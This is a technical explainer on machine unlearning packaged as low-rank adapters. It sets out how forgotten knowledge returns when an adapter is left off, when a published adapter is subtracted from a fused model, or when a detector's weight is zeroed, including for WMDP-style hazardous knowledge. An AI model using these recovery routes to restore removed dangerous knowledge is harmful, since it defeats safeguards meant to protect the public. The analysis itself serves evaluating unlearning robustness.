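# Recovering forgotten knowledge when machine unlearning is delivered as a low-rank adapter

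## What is a forgetting adapter, and in what forms is it handed over?

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of chosen training data. Most current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that predict text using billions of stored numbers called weights. People may ask a company to delete their personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Authors may object to a model that can reproduce their books, and some developers want to remove information that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data reliably solves these problems, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate the result of retraining with a short round of extra training on the finished model.

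Several recent unlearning methods put the whole change to the model into a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to the original weights, which stay unchanged. The adapter takes little compute to train and is small enough to send as a separate file. But those original weights still hold the knowledge, and they may end up on the same disk as the adapter. Whether the forgetting lasts depends a good deal on which files the recipient gets and on what the recipient wants.

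### Forgetting as a training objective

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model must keep working. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal as making the model behave like one that saw only the retain set. That model is called the retrained reference, and both unlearning and recovery are measured against it. In experiments, making it usually takes less compute than full retraining. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, take a general model that has seen neither set, fine-tune one copy on both sets and another on the retain set alone, and use the second copy as the reference.

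The simplest forgetting objective is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Normal training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

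As the probability of an answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the optimizer keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent alone soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Their alternative is negative preference optimization, or NPO. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

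$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The added 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor at zero. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, each example's gradient is the one it would have under gradient ascent, multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start $\rho=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, an answer whose probability has fallen by a factor of ten billion has a multiplier of about 0.18. Such a drop is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore have less and less influence on training. This effect disappears as $\beta$ goes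 to zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then becomes gradient ascent.

Neither objective mentions the data that the model should keep. Developers therefore add a retain term, most simply the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

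The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and keeping, and it has no agreed value. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, searched values from 0.1 to 300. They also tried a different retain term, which penalizes any drift in the model's output probabilities from those of the starting model.

### Putting the change into an adapter

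Nothing in these formulas fixes which weights the optimizer may change. It can change all of them, or it can work through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune very large models. A language model consists mostly of big weight matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and learns an addition to it:

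$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the update is zero at first and the model behaves as it did without the adapter.

A low-rank adapter is small because its two matrices are thin. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as its example. A full square matrix of that width has $4096\times4096=16{,}777{,}216$ entries. The two thin matrices together have $8\times(4096+4096)=65{,}536$, or one for every 256 in the full matrix.

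A forgetting adapter is a low-rank adapter trained to make a model forget. An early example is the LoKU method in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024). A more recent one is LUNE (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. LUNE trains the adapter to answer questions with statements that contradict the fact to be forgotten, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". The paper describes this step as lowering the probability of the contradicting answer, but the loss as written raises it, which makes the old answer less likely because the probabilities must sum to one. The method needs no retain set. On a test with made-up authors, the adapted model avoided the old answer on 89.0% of the prompts and kept 94.4% of its performance on unrelated tasks.

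Developers have good reasons to distribute forgetting as a low-rank adapter. Liu and colleagues train between 0.1% and 1% of the parameters and estimate a total saving in compute and memory of about a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning. The files are also much smaller. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB, and they calculate that a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. People already share such files, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made LoRA modules on public sites such as Hugging Face.

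The last reason is that one adapter might work on many models. When a developer releases a model's weights, other people train them further, producing descendants of the original model. An adapter is only an addition to matrices of a given shape, so the developer could offer one file to the owners of every descendant that has kept that shape. Whether the file would still cause forgetting in weights it wasn't trained for is an open empirical question. A drawback is that anyone who can use such an adapter already has a model that contains the knowledge.

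LUNE leaves the original model's weights unchanged by design, which Liu and colleagues count as a strength. They call its updates "reversible" and mention rollback as a use. This is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but much less reassuring if the goal was to remove the knowledge. Their success score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone, because it only counts prompts on which the old answer fails to appear while the adapter is on.

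### A model with nine weights

A toy case makes the bookkeeping visible. Take a "model" that consists of a single 3 by 3 matrix. It has three questions, each written as a column with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, and the right answer to each question is that same column. The identity matrix answers all three correctly:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The forget set is the first question with its answer, and the retain set is the other two. Let $\alpha=r=1$ and choose

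$$B=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_0+BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update has rank one and changes a single entry. The first question now produces a column of zeros, which is no answer at all, while the second and third questions work as before. (With matrices this small the adapter saves little: six numbers against nine.)

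The forgetting in this example is perfect, because the unlearned model is identical to the retrained reference. Suppose someone starts from a matrix of zeros and trains it on only the second and third questions. Those two inputs have a zero in the first position, so they never affect the first column of the matrix, and training ends at exactly the matrix on the right. Real adapters fall far short of this. They lower the probability of some answers until training stops, and nobody can tell from the weights what remains. But the toy case shows that how well the adapter forgets is a separate question from what the recipient has. Even with perfect forgetting, a recipient who gets $W_0$ and the adapter as two files has the identity matrix, with the first answer intact.

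### Three forms of delivery and two kinds of holder

Software can apply an adapter in two ways. It can keep $W_0$ and $BA$ separate and add their outputs each time the model runs, or it can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and store the sum, which produces a fused model. Hu and colleagues recommend fusing where speed matters because it removes the extra computation. Abitante and colleagues fuse their forgetting adapters into Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, before they compress it. A developer who fuses may also publish the adapter, so there are three forms of delivery: an unfused adapter, a fused model alone, and a fused model with its adapter.

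| Form of delivery | What the recipient gets | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | $W_0$, and $B$ and $A$ in another file | The identity, plus six numbers |
| Fused model, adapter also published | $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, and $B$ and $A$ | The matrix with a zero in its first entry, plus six numbers |
| Fused model alone | $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | The matrix with a zero in its first entry |

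All three forms give the same answers, up to rounding, when the recipient uses them as intended, so a benchmark that only queries the finished model cannot distinguish them. They differ in what else the recipient could do. The second form can arise without any plan, even though fusing seems to make the adapter file redundant, because a developer may publish the adapter for people who already have the original model and a fused version for everybody else. The table also assumes that the recipient has no other source for $W_0$. If the developer has previously released the original weights, copies are still around and the choice of form matters much less.

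A holder is anyone who has a model's weights on their own machine and can run or change them. Someone who types questions into a company's website is not a holder, though a fair amount of the case for unlearning was made with such users in mind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that keeps its weights private and removes hazardous knowledge before serving the model, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain that knowledge. That provider is the only holder, and it wants the forgetting to last.

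Once the weights are handed over, the holder's intentions matter. A careless holder has no interest in the forgotten knowledge but may bring it back by accident if they load the model without the adapter, store the weights in fewer bits to fit a smaller machine (quantization), or fine-tune the model for an unrelated job. An unwilling holder wants the knowledge and will work to recover it. They can do all of these things on purpose, and they can also subtract a published adapter from a fused model or try to work out an unpublished one.

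How much protection is needed depends on whether the holder is careless or unwilling. A hospital that has agreed to delete a patient's record will probably be careless at worst, so a form of delivery that survives ordinary handling is enough. With knowledge about pathogens, the people to worry about are unwilling almost by definition, and protection against accidents is little evidence of protection against them.

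### The three tests that most experiments use

Experiments on unlearning and recovery rely on a few benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, as the de facto testbed for language models. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tune a model on all of these pairs, then apply an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

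TOFU reports two numbers, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measurements on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts, in an average that falls close to zero if any one of them does. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU takes the ratio of the probability that a model gives to wrong answers to the probability that it gives to a rephrased right one, and the test compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models. A high p-value means that the test detects no difference between them. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached even 0.05 when forgetting two authors.

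MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria, and other papers tend to quote the scores from four of them.

- Verbatim memorization gives the model the opening of a forgotten passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original.
- Knowledge memorization does the same with answers to questions about the text.
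- Privacy leakage tests whether an outsider could tell that the text had been in the training data, with the retrained reference as the zero point.
- Utility is the question-answering score on the retain set.

The matching scores run from 0 to 100 and count overlapping words, so a model can pick up points without knowing anything.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that the test doesn't teach the dangerous material itself. A good result is low accuracy on WMDP, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and unchanged accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Researchers typically use the papers and documents that come with the benchmark as the forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set, as *Disentangling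 Forgetting from Utility* (2026) illustrates. WMDP has no retrained reference, because the models learned this knowledge somewhere in their original training, and making a reference would mean repeating that training on filtered data.

### How much came back, and compared with what?

A recovery attempt takes an unlearned model, does something to it, and measures the score on the forgotten material again. The recovery rate is the share of the lost score that returns:

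$$R=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{unlearned}}}{S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

On the MUSE news articles, the original model in Lee and colleagues' experiments scores 63.9 for knowledge memorization, and gradient ascent with a retain term lowers the score to 31.0. If some treatment then raised it to a hypothetical 55.0, the model would have regained 24.0 of the 32.9 points it lost, a recovery rate of 73%.

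That 73% alone does not show that the knowledge was still in the weights, because if the treatment involved fine-tuning on related text, the model may have learned the material afresh. To distinguish recovery from new learning, the same treatment can be given to the retrained reference, which never saw the articles and so has nothing to recover. The reference starts at 33.1. If the treatment raises it to 50.0, a model with no hidden knowledge can gain 16.9 points, and only the remaining 7.1 points of the unlearned model's gain are evidence of recovery. If the reference stays near 33, practically the whole gain is recovery. This control matters most for treatments that bring in new text, since leaving an adapter off teaches the model nothing.

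The reference also guards against overstating recovery when unlearning has gone too far. Gradient ascent without a retain term lowers the knowledge score on the news articles to 0.0. A treatment that raised it to 33.1 would have a recovery rate of 52%, but the model would know no more about the articles than one that had never seen them. Lee and colleagues found that this model also scores 0.0 on the retain set, which means it was no longer producing usable answers to anything. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore come from the model regaining the ability to write sentences.

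The opposite problem appears when unlearning hardly worked. NPO with a retain term leaves the news score at 54.6, with only 9.3 points to recover, so two points of random variation would look like a recovery rate of over 20%. Any recovery percentage should appear with the raw scores and, ideally, the retrained reference. WMDP has no such reference, but an experimenter can partly compensate by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that do not follow from them.

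## What returns when the adapter is left off?

When a developer ships a forgetting adapter as a separate file, anyone who runs the model without that file gets the original model back, with all of the forgotten knowledge. This takes no skill, and someone may do it without noticing. A few designs behave differently, because they change the stored weights before training starts or because the knowledge was stored in an adapter to begin with.

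### Why the recovery is exact

With an ordinary low-rank adapter attached, each adapted layer turns its input $x$ into

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Without the adapter, the second term drops out and $h=W_0x$. Training changed only $B$ and $A$, so $W_0$ is the same, bit for bit, as before the unlearning. The model therefore gives every possible answer the probability it gave originally. Its score on any test returns to $S_{\text{original}}$, which makes the recovery rate 100%. (Subtracting an update from a fused model is less exact, because fusing rounds the stored numbers.)

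In the nine-weight model, the adapter blanks the first answer by adding $(-1,0,0)^\top$ to it, so the answer returns if the holder leaves the adapter off. For the other two questions, $Ax=0$, so the adapter adds nothing to their answers.

### Switching an adapter off in software

Many people use Hu and colleagues' method through PEFT, a Hugging Face library. Besides the two low-rank matrices, PEFT can train a model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Switching off the matrices doesn't undo any changes to the biases. A holder can avoid this problem by reloading the original file.

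Removing an adapter is a routine operation. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide to its main model library, lists deleting adapters alongside loading, adding, training and switching them. In a thread on the company's forum, *How to unload an adapter in PEFT?*, a user asks how to get the original weights back after loading an adapter, and another user points to the `unload()` method.

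PyTorch's *disable_adapter*, a documentation page for the torchtune library, describes a switch that turns off all of a model's adapters for one block of code and then turns them on again. The page gives the example of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on preferred answers and compares it with a reference model. Disabling the adapter gives the program that reference without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. NPO needs the same comparison with the starting model, so a program that trains a forgetting adapter with NPO could bring the original model back at every training step to save memory.

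The forum user wanted to switch between adapters in real time, so that one model could do several jobs. Such a server keeps one copy of the original weights and picks an adapter for each request. If a request names no adapter, or names one for translation instead of the one for forgetting, the server answers using the original model. The operator would see no error message, because the original is a complete, working model. Tests of general quality wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since the original usually does at least as well on them as the unlearned model. To catch it, the operator would have to test the server on some questions from the forget set after every change.

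### Adapters beside an untouched model

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces a forgetting method called UUE, which adds a module after a layer without changing the layer's weights. The module replaces the layer's output $h$ with $Uh$. The matrix $U$ starts as the identity, so at first the module does nothing. Training then adds a change $\Delta U$, chosen to disrupt the outputs for the forget set while barely changing those for the retain set.

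To find such a change, the method collects the layer's outputs on the retain set and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. It allows $\Delta U$ to act only on those directions, called the near-null space. For each forgotten example, it also constructs an output that would make the old answer more likely and pushes the real output towards the opposite of it. A penalty $\lambda_1$ limits the size of the change, and a formula then gives the best $\Delta U$ without further training.

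In the toy model, the retained outputs use only the second and third positions, so $\Delta U$ may act only on the first. The forgotten output is $(1,0,0)^\top$, which already gives the right answer, so the method pushes it towards $(-1,0,0)^\top$. The formula puts $-2/(1+\lambda_1)$ in the first entry of $\Delta U$ and zero everywhere else. With $\lambda_1=1$ that entry is $-1$, so the module blanks the first answer just as the low-rank adapter did. Removing the module leaves $h$ as it was.

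The paper states that removing the adapter restores the original computation. It reports no test of removal, but little needs testing because the result follows from the arithmetic. On Llama-2-7B, with two TOFU authors to forget, the low-rank version of UUE lowers the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones from 0.952 to 0.449, compared with 0.397 for the retrained reference. Without the adapter, the score returns to 0.952. On Yi-34B-Chat, the full version of UUE lowers accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 75.3% to 45.2%, and removal would restore all 30 points.

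The same paper calls methods that leave a model's parameters alone "easy to deploy but insecure", since the knowledge may still be accessible. It classes UUE with the methods that update parameters, because it counts newly inserted modules as part of the model. That makes some sense for a user who can only send prompts to the finished system. The distinction makes no difference to a holder, because UUE also leaves the weights that contain the knowledge unchanged.

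Image generators raise the same issue. Most are diffusion models, for which Hugging Face describes LoRA as tremendously popular. A developer can train an adapter, called a concept eraser, that stops such a model from drawing, say, a particular artist's style. Hobbyists publish many further-trained versions of the best-known image models, called community checkpoints. Users can move a concept eraser from one checkpoint to another, and if they leave it off, they get the checkpoint without the erasure. This may be worse than getting the developer's original model back, because if somebody has trained the checkpoint on that artist's pictures, it will draw the style better than the original did.

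### Adapters behind a detector

Some systems leave the adapter off on purpose for most prompts. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes O3, a framework for handling successive deletion requests. O3 trains a single adapter to give random answers or replies such as "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten data. A separate detector measures how closely each prompt resembles that data and sets the adapter's strength accordingly.

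The detector is a smaller language model that the developer trains on the forget set. For every prompt, it measures how far the prompt's internal representation lies from the average of the forgotten examples and how similar it is to the nearest one. It does this at each of its layers and draws a boundary around the scores typical of forgotten data. The prompt's distance from that boundary determines a weight $w(x)$, and the main model computes

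$$h=W_0x+w(x)\,BAx.$$

In the toy case, the first entry of the matrix becomes $1-w$, so setting $w=1$ removes the answer and setting $w=0$ restores the original model.

Gao and colleagues compute the weight as $w=\sigma\big(10\,(1-|p-p'|)\big)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $|p-p'|$ is 0 for a prompt whose distance is typical of forgotten data and approaches 1 for a prompt far from that data. A typical forgotten prompt therefore gets a weight of almost 1. But an unrelated prompt gets $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so the formula as printed never turns the adapter down by more than half. The paper also describes detaching the adapter and using the original model when the weight is relatively low, so the software presumably applies a cut-off.

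After three rounds of deletion on TOFU, O3 lowered accuracy on the forgotten authors from 85.3% to 15.5% on the questions used for unlearning, and from 90.0% to 19.7% on other questions. Accuracy on the remaining authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%, and on general facts from 86.3% to 86.1%. This is a very good result by the standards of unlearning, but much of it follows from the design, because if the detector works, the original model, or something close to it, answers prompts unrelated to the forgotten data.

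An unwilling holder of an O3 system doesn't need to remove the adapter, because setting $w$ to zero for every prompt has the same effect. A careless holder also has a reason to drop the detector, since O3 adds 5.6% to the computation needed for each answer. Without the detector, the adapter is either fully on or off for every prompt, depending on how they rewrite the code. Unlike with an ordinary adapter, a user who has no access to the model's weights could also get a forgotten answer by wording a question so unusually that the detector sets $w$ low.

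### Adapters that begin by changing the model

So far the stored weights have been the original ones. LoKU, the method in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, changes them before training starts to speed up forgetting. On the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, unlearning with LoKU's forgetting loss took an average of 11.4 passes over the forget set with an ordinary rank-16 adapter and 6.0 with a specially prepared one. The model also kept more of its general ability with the prepared adapter.

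The preparation starts by estimating how much each weight matters for the forget set relative to the retain set. The estimate uses Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the training loss: if a small change to a weight would strongly affect the loss on some data, the weight matters for that data. LoKU then finds the low-rank product $B^*A^*$ that best approximates $W_0$, counting errors in the important rows more heavily. It puts this product into the adapter and subtracts it from the stored matrix:

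$$W^*=W_0-B^*A^*.$$

At this point the stored matrix and the adapter still add up to $W_0$, so the model behaves as before. Training then changes the adapter to a different product $B'A'$, and the unlearned model is $W^*+B'A'$. Leaving the adapter off gives $W^*$, which is neither the original nor the unlearned model.

In the toy case, if the first row has the highest importance, LoKU with rank one moves the 1 in the first entry into the adapter and leaves a zero in the stored matrix. Training then only has to shrink the adapter to zero. The first answer stays hidden when the adapter is left off, instead of returning as it would with an ordinary adapter.

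Real matrices don't separate this neatly. The part that LoKU moves into the adapter probably also affects outputs unrelated to the forget set, so the model might generate worse text with $W^*$ alone. The part left in $W^*$ might still hold some of the forgotten knowledge. The paper's main experiments evaluate the complete model, not $W^*$ by itself, so they don't settle whether either happens.

The toy case also reveals a trap. The finished adapter there is all zeros, because the forgetting happened in the stored matrix. If a holder adds that adapter to an ordinary copy of the original model instead of to $W^*$, they get $W_0+0$, and the first answer is intact. With a real LoKU adapter, the same mistake produces $W_0+B'A'$, a model that nobody trained and that may well know the forgotten material. A developer can prevent this by converting the adapter before release. The total change from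 the original weights is

$$B'A'-B^*A^*=\begin{pmatrix}B'&-B^*\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A'\\A^*\end{pmatrix},$$

which is an ordinary adapter of up to twice the rank, made to fit $W_0$. PEFT's documentation recommends a special way of saving for LoRA-GA, another method that alters the stored weights at the start. But after the conversion, leaving the adapter off returns the original model exactly. The version that is easier to use correctly is also the easier one to undo.

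It isn't always clear which kind of method a paper describes. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a non-zero adapter. The method finds $r$ directions in which a layer's outputs vary a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set, collects them in a matrix $Q$, and sets $B=Q$ and $A=Q^\top W_0$. The paper describes $W_0$ as fixed during training. If the software never subtracts the adapter's starting value from $W_0$, training begins from $W_0+QQ^\top W_0$, which in the toy case doubles the first answer before anything suppresses it. Leaving the adapter off would then return the original model, and for the Zephyr-7B model tested in the paper, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions would go from 41.8% back to 64.7%. If the software does subtract it, as LoKU's does, the stored matrix is $(I-QQ^\top)W_0$, and leaving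 the adapter off gives a model with those directions missing.

### Adapters that held the knowledge themselves

Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *MAAT*, store the knowledge in the adapter from the start. They first teach a model a set of facts through a low-rank adapter, which they don't fuse into the model. Then they edit the adapter to remove half of the facts. They combine gradient ascent with deleting or reducing the parts of the adapter that respond most to the forgotten facts, then repair the rest. The base model stays frozen throughout.

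If a holder leaves this adapter off, they lose the retained facts along with the forgotten ones. To undo the edit, they need the adapter file from before it. The procedure begins by saving a copy of that file to compare against during training. If the developer deletes the copy afterwards and ships only the edited adapter, the holder can't undo the edit by switching anything off. Some designs keep removable data in separate modules from the beginning for this reason.

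One of the baselines comes close to testing what happens when the adapter is left off. It subtracts the whole learned update once, which, if the code follows the description, returns the model to its state before it learned the facts. On Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, this removed 99.8% of the answers the model was meant to forget, but kept only 0.4% of those it was meant to retain. MAAT removed 77.4% and kept 71.6%, so the model with the edited adapter still gave more than a fifth of the answers it was meant to forget.

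On Google's Gemma 3-4B, the same subtraction left 18% of the forgotten answers and 25% of the retained ones. The benchmark includes questions about real people, such as the date the Indian nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak died, so Gemma may have learned some of the answers in its original training. Editing the adapter cannot remove those answers from the base model.

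## What can be done with a published adapter after it has been fused?

A holder who has both a fused model and the adapter that went into it can subtract one from the other. The stored matrix is the sum of the original weights and the update, so

$$\Big(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=W_0.$$

Subtracting the adapter's update from every adapted matrix restores the original weights, apart from rounding, and the forgotten knowledge. In the nine-weight model, the fused matrix has a 0 in its first entry and $BA$ has a $-1$ there. Subtracting gives $0-(-1)=1$, so the first answer returns. The holder can do this with only the adapter file and the values of $\alpha$ and $r$, which usually come in a small settings file beside it. No data or training is needed.

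This result is a derivation, and the nearest experiment tested the reverse case. As a baseline, Yagnik and colleagues subtracted an entire adapter that had taught a model some facts, to make the model forget them. Subtracting a forgetting adapter should instead bring answers back, but they didn't test one.

### When somebody has trained the fused model further

Many holders will have a descendant of the fused model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. Suppose a developer releases a fused model and somebody else fine-tunes it to summarize contracts, which changes the weights by a further amount $D$. Subtracting the adapter from this descendant gives

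$$\Big(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA+D\Big)-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=W_0+D.$$

The holder therefore keeps the weight changes from the later training and removes only those that caused the forgetting. In the toy case, suppose the later training teaches the model to answer the second question with the third column. Subtracting the adapter then restores the first answer and does not change the new second answer.

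Subtracting the adapter will probably restore the forgotten knowledge in a real model, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Training produced $D$ with the adapter in place, so it adjusted the later layers to inputs that the adapter had altered, and removing the adapter changes those inputs. The later training may also have damaged the forgotten knowledge, as fine-tuning often damages knowledge that the training data doesn't cover. Or it may have taught the model the forgotten answers again. In the toy case, that would put a 1 back in the first entry, and subtraction would then raise it to 2, twice the correct value. A real network might produce odd outputs instead.

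### Adding and subtracting what models have learned

Researchers have added and subtracted weight changes for several years, a practice called task arithmetic. *RE-Adapt* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) summarizes the original work, in which Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the difference a task vector. Adding a task vector to a model gives it the skill learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting the vector suppresses that skill. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were almost at right angles to each other, which helps explain why they interfere so little.

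Subtraction soon became an unlearning method. A developer trains the model on the unwanted material and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The survey *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023) describes doing this with a low-rank adapter by keeping $A$ and replacing $B$ with $-B$. *LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the sign of either matrix. Changing both would have no effect because the minus signs cancel. *NegMerge* (2024) merges several task vectors before subtracting them.

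Undoing a fused adapter uses the same subtraction as unlearning by negation but relies on fewer assumptions. Negation moves the model to $W_0-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the task vector. Nobody has trained a model at that point, so experiments have to show whether it works well. Subtracting an adapter from an untouched fused model returns it to weights that the developer already used. The holder reaches a new point, $W_0+D$, only when subtracting the adapter from a descendant of the fused model, and the evidence from task arithmetic is relevant in that case.

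Fleshman and Van Durme's own experiments come close to this case. They wanted to teach new facts to a model that follows instructions without spoiling its ability to follow them. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained model from those of its instruction-tuned version to isolate the instruction training as a difference $\Delta$. Then they trained the pretrained model on new text, which gave a second change $\Psi$, and combined everything:

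$$\Omega=\Phi+a\Psi+b\Delta.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the pretrained model, and $a$ and $b$ are scaling factors. $\Psi$ and $\Delta$ were never optimized together, yet their combination outperformed other ways of fine-tuning on question answering in tests on models from the Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral families. This is encouraging for a holder who wants to separate $D$ from a forgetting adapter, since it shows that two changes can work together even if one was learned without the other.

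The most reliable setting was 0.5 for both factors, which suggests some interference at full strength. Someone with a model descended from the fused one could likewise subtract 70% or 120% of the adapter, for example, choosing the percentage by testing the model on a few questions about the forgotten material.

### What rounding does to the subtraction

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (roughly 0.016 to 0.031), neighbouring bfloat16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. Fusing adds the update to the original weight and rounds the sum to the nearest available value. If the update to a weight near 0.02 is smaller than half the spacing, about 0.00006, the sum rounds back to the original weight and that part of the forgetting disappears. A fused model may therefore forget slightly less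 than the same model with a separate adapter. (Storing the weights in four bits causes the same kind of loss on a much larger scale.)

Rounding also affects how accurately the original weights can be recovered. Suppose a weight is 0.0200195, a value the software can store exactly, and the adapter changes it by $-0.0002$. The sum is 0.0198195, which the software stores as 0.0197754. If the holder subtracts the update in higher precision, the result is 0.0199754, about 0.00004 from the original. For weights in this range, the error can't exceed half the spacing between storable values.

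The holder can usually get closer to the original weight by rounding the result to bfloat16 again. This rounds 0.0199754 to 0.0200195, which is exactly the original weight. It works because the original weight was a bfloat16 value and the error is less than half the spacing between such values. It can fail when the update pushes a weight into a range with coarser spacing. For example, a weight of 0.0311279 with an update of 0.0003 moves past 1/32, where the spacing doubles, and comes back as 0.03125, one step too high. Such errors should have very little effect on the forgotten knowledge, because they are about as large as the rounding errors the model already tolerates.

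### Fusions that need more than plain subtraction

A developer may scale the adapter before fusing it, for instance to forget a little less and keep more general ability. If the fused weights contain only a fraction $c$ of the update, subtracting all of it leaves

$$W_0-(1-c)\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

With $c=0.5$, the first entry of the toy matrix is 0.5 after fusing and 1.5 after the subtraction. The holder only has to find one unknown number, so trying a few values on some forgotten questions should be enough.

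Merging the adapter with others can be harder to undo. If the developer adds the complete updates, subtracting one leaves the rest, just as with a descendant. But Lv and colleagues define the addition of adapters as adding their matrices part by part, which gives

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms mix the adapters, so a holder who subtracts only $B_1A_1$ leaves both terms in the model. The holder needs both adapter files to calculate them. With both files, they can compute the whole product, subtract it, and add back whichever update they want to keep.

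Fusing into a quantized model leads to a different mistake. The software decodes the stored weights, adds the update, and rounds each sum to one of a small number of values. Where the update is less than half a quantization step, rounding restores the original value. If the holder then subtracts the full update in high precision, they remove a change that the fused model never contained, leaving those weights at $W_0-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Rounding to the same grid again corrects this if the holder knows the grid. Some formats use a new grid for every block of weights, so even that may not be exact.

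Two of the adapter designs described earlier also need different treatment. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* changes the stored weights to $W_0-B^*A^*$ before training. Subtracting the final adapter returns those altered weights, so the holder also needs the starting adapter to recover $W_0$. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* multiplies a layer's output by a matrix $U$ instead of adding to it. Fusing this adapter changes the stored matrix to $UW_0$, and undoing that requires multiplying by the inverse of $U$.

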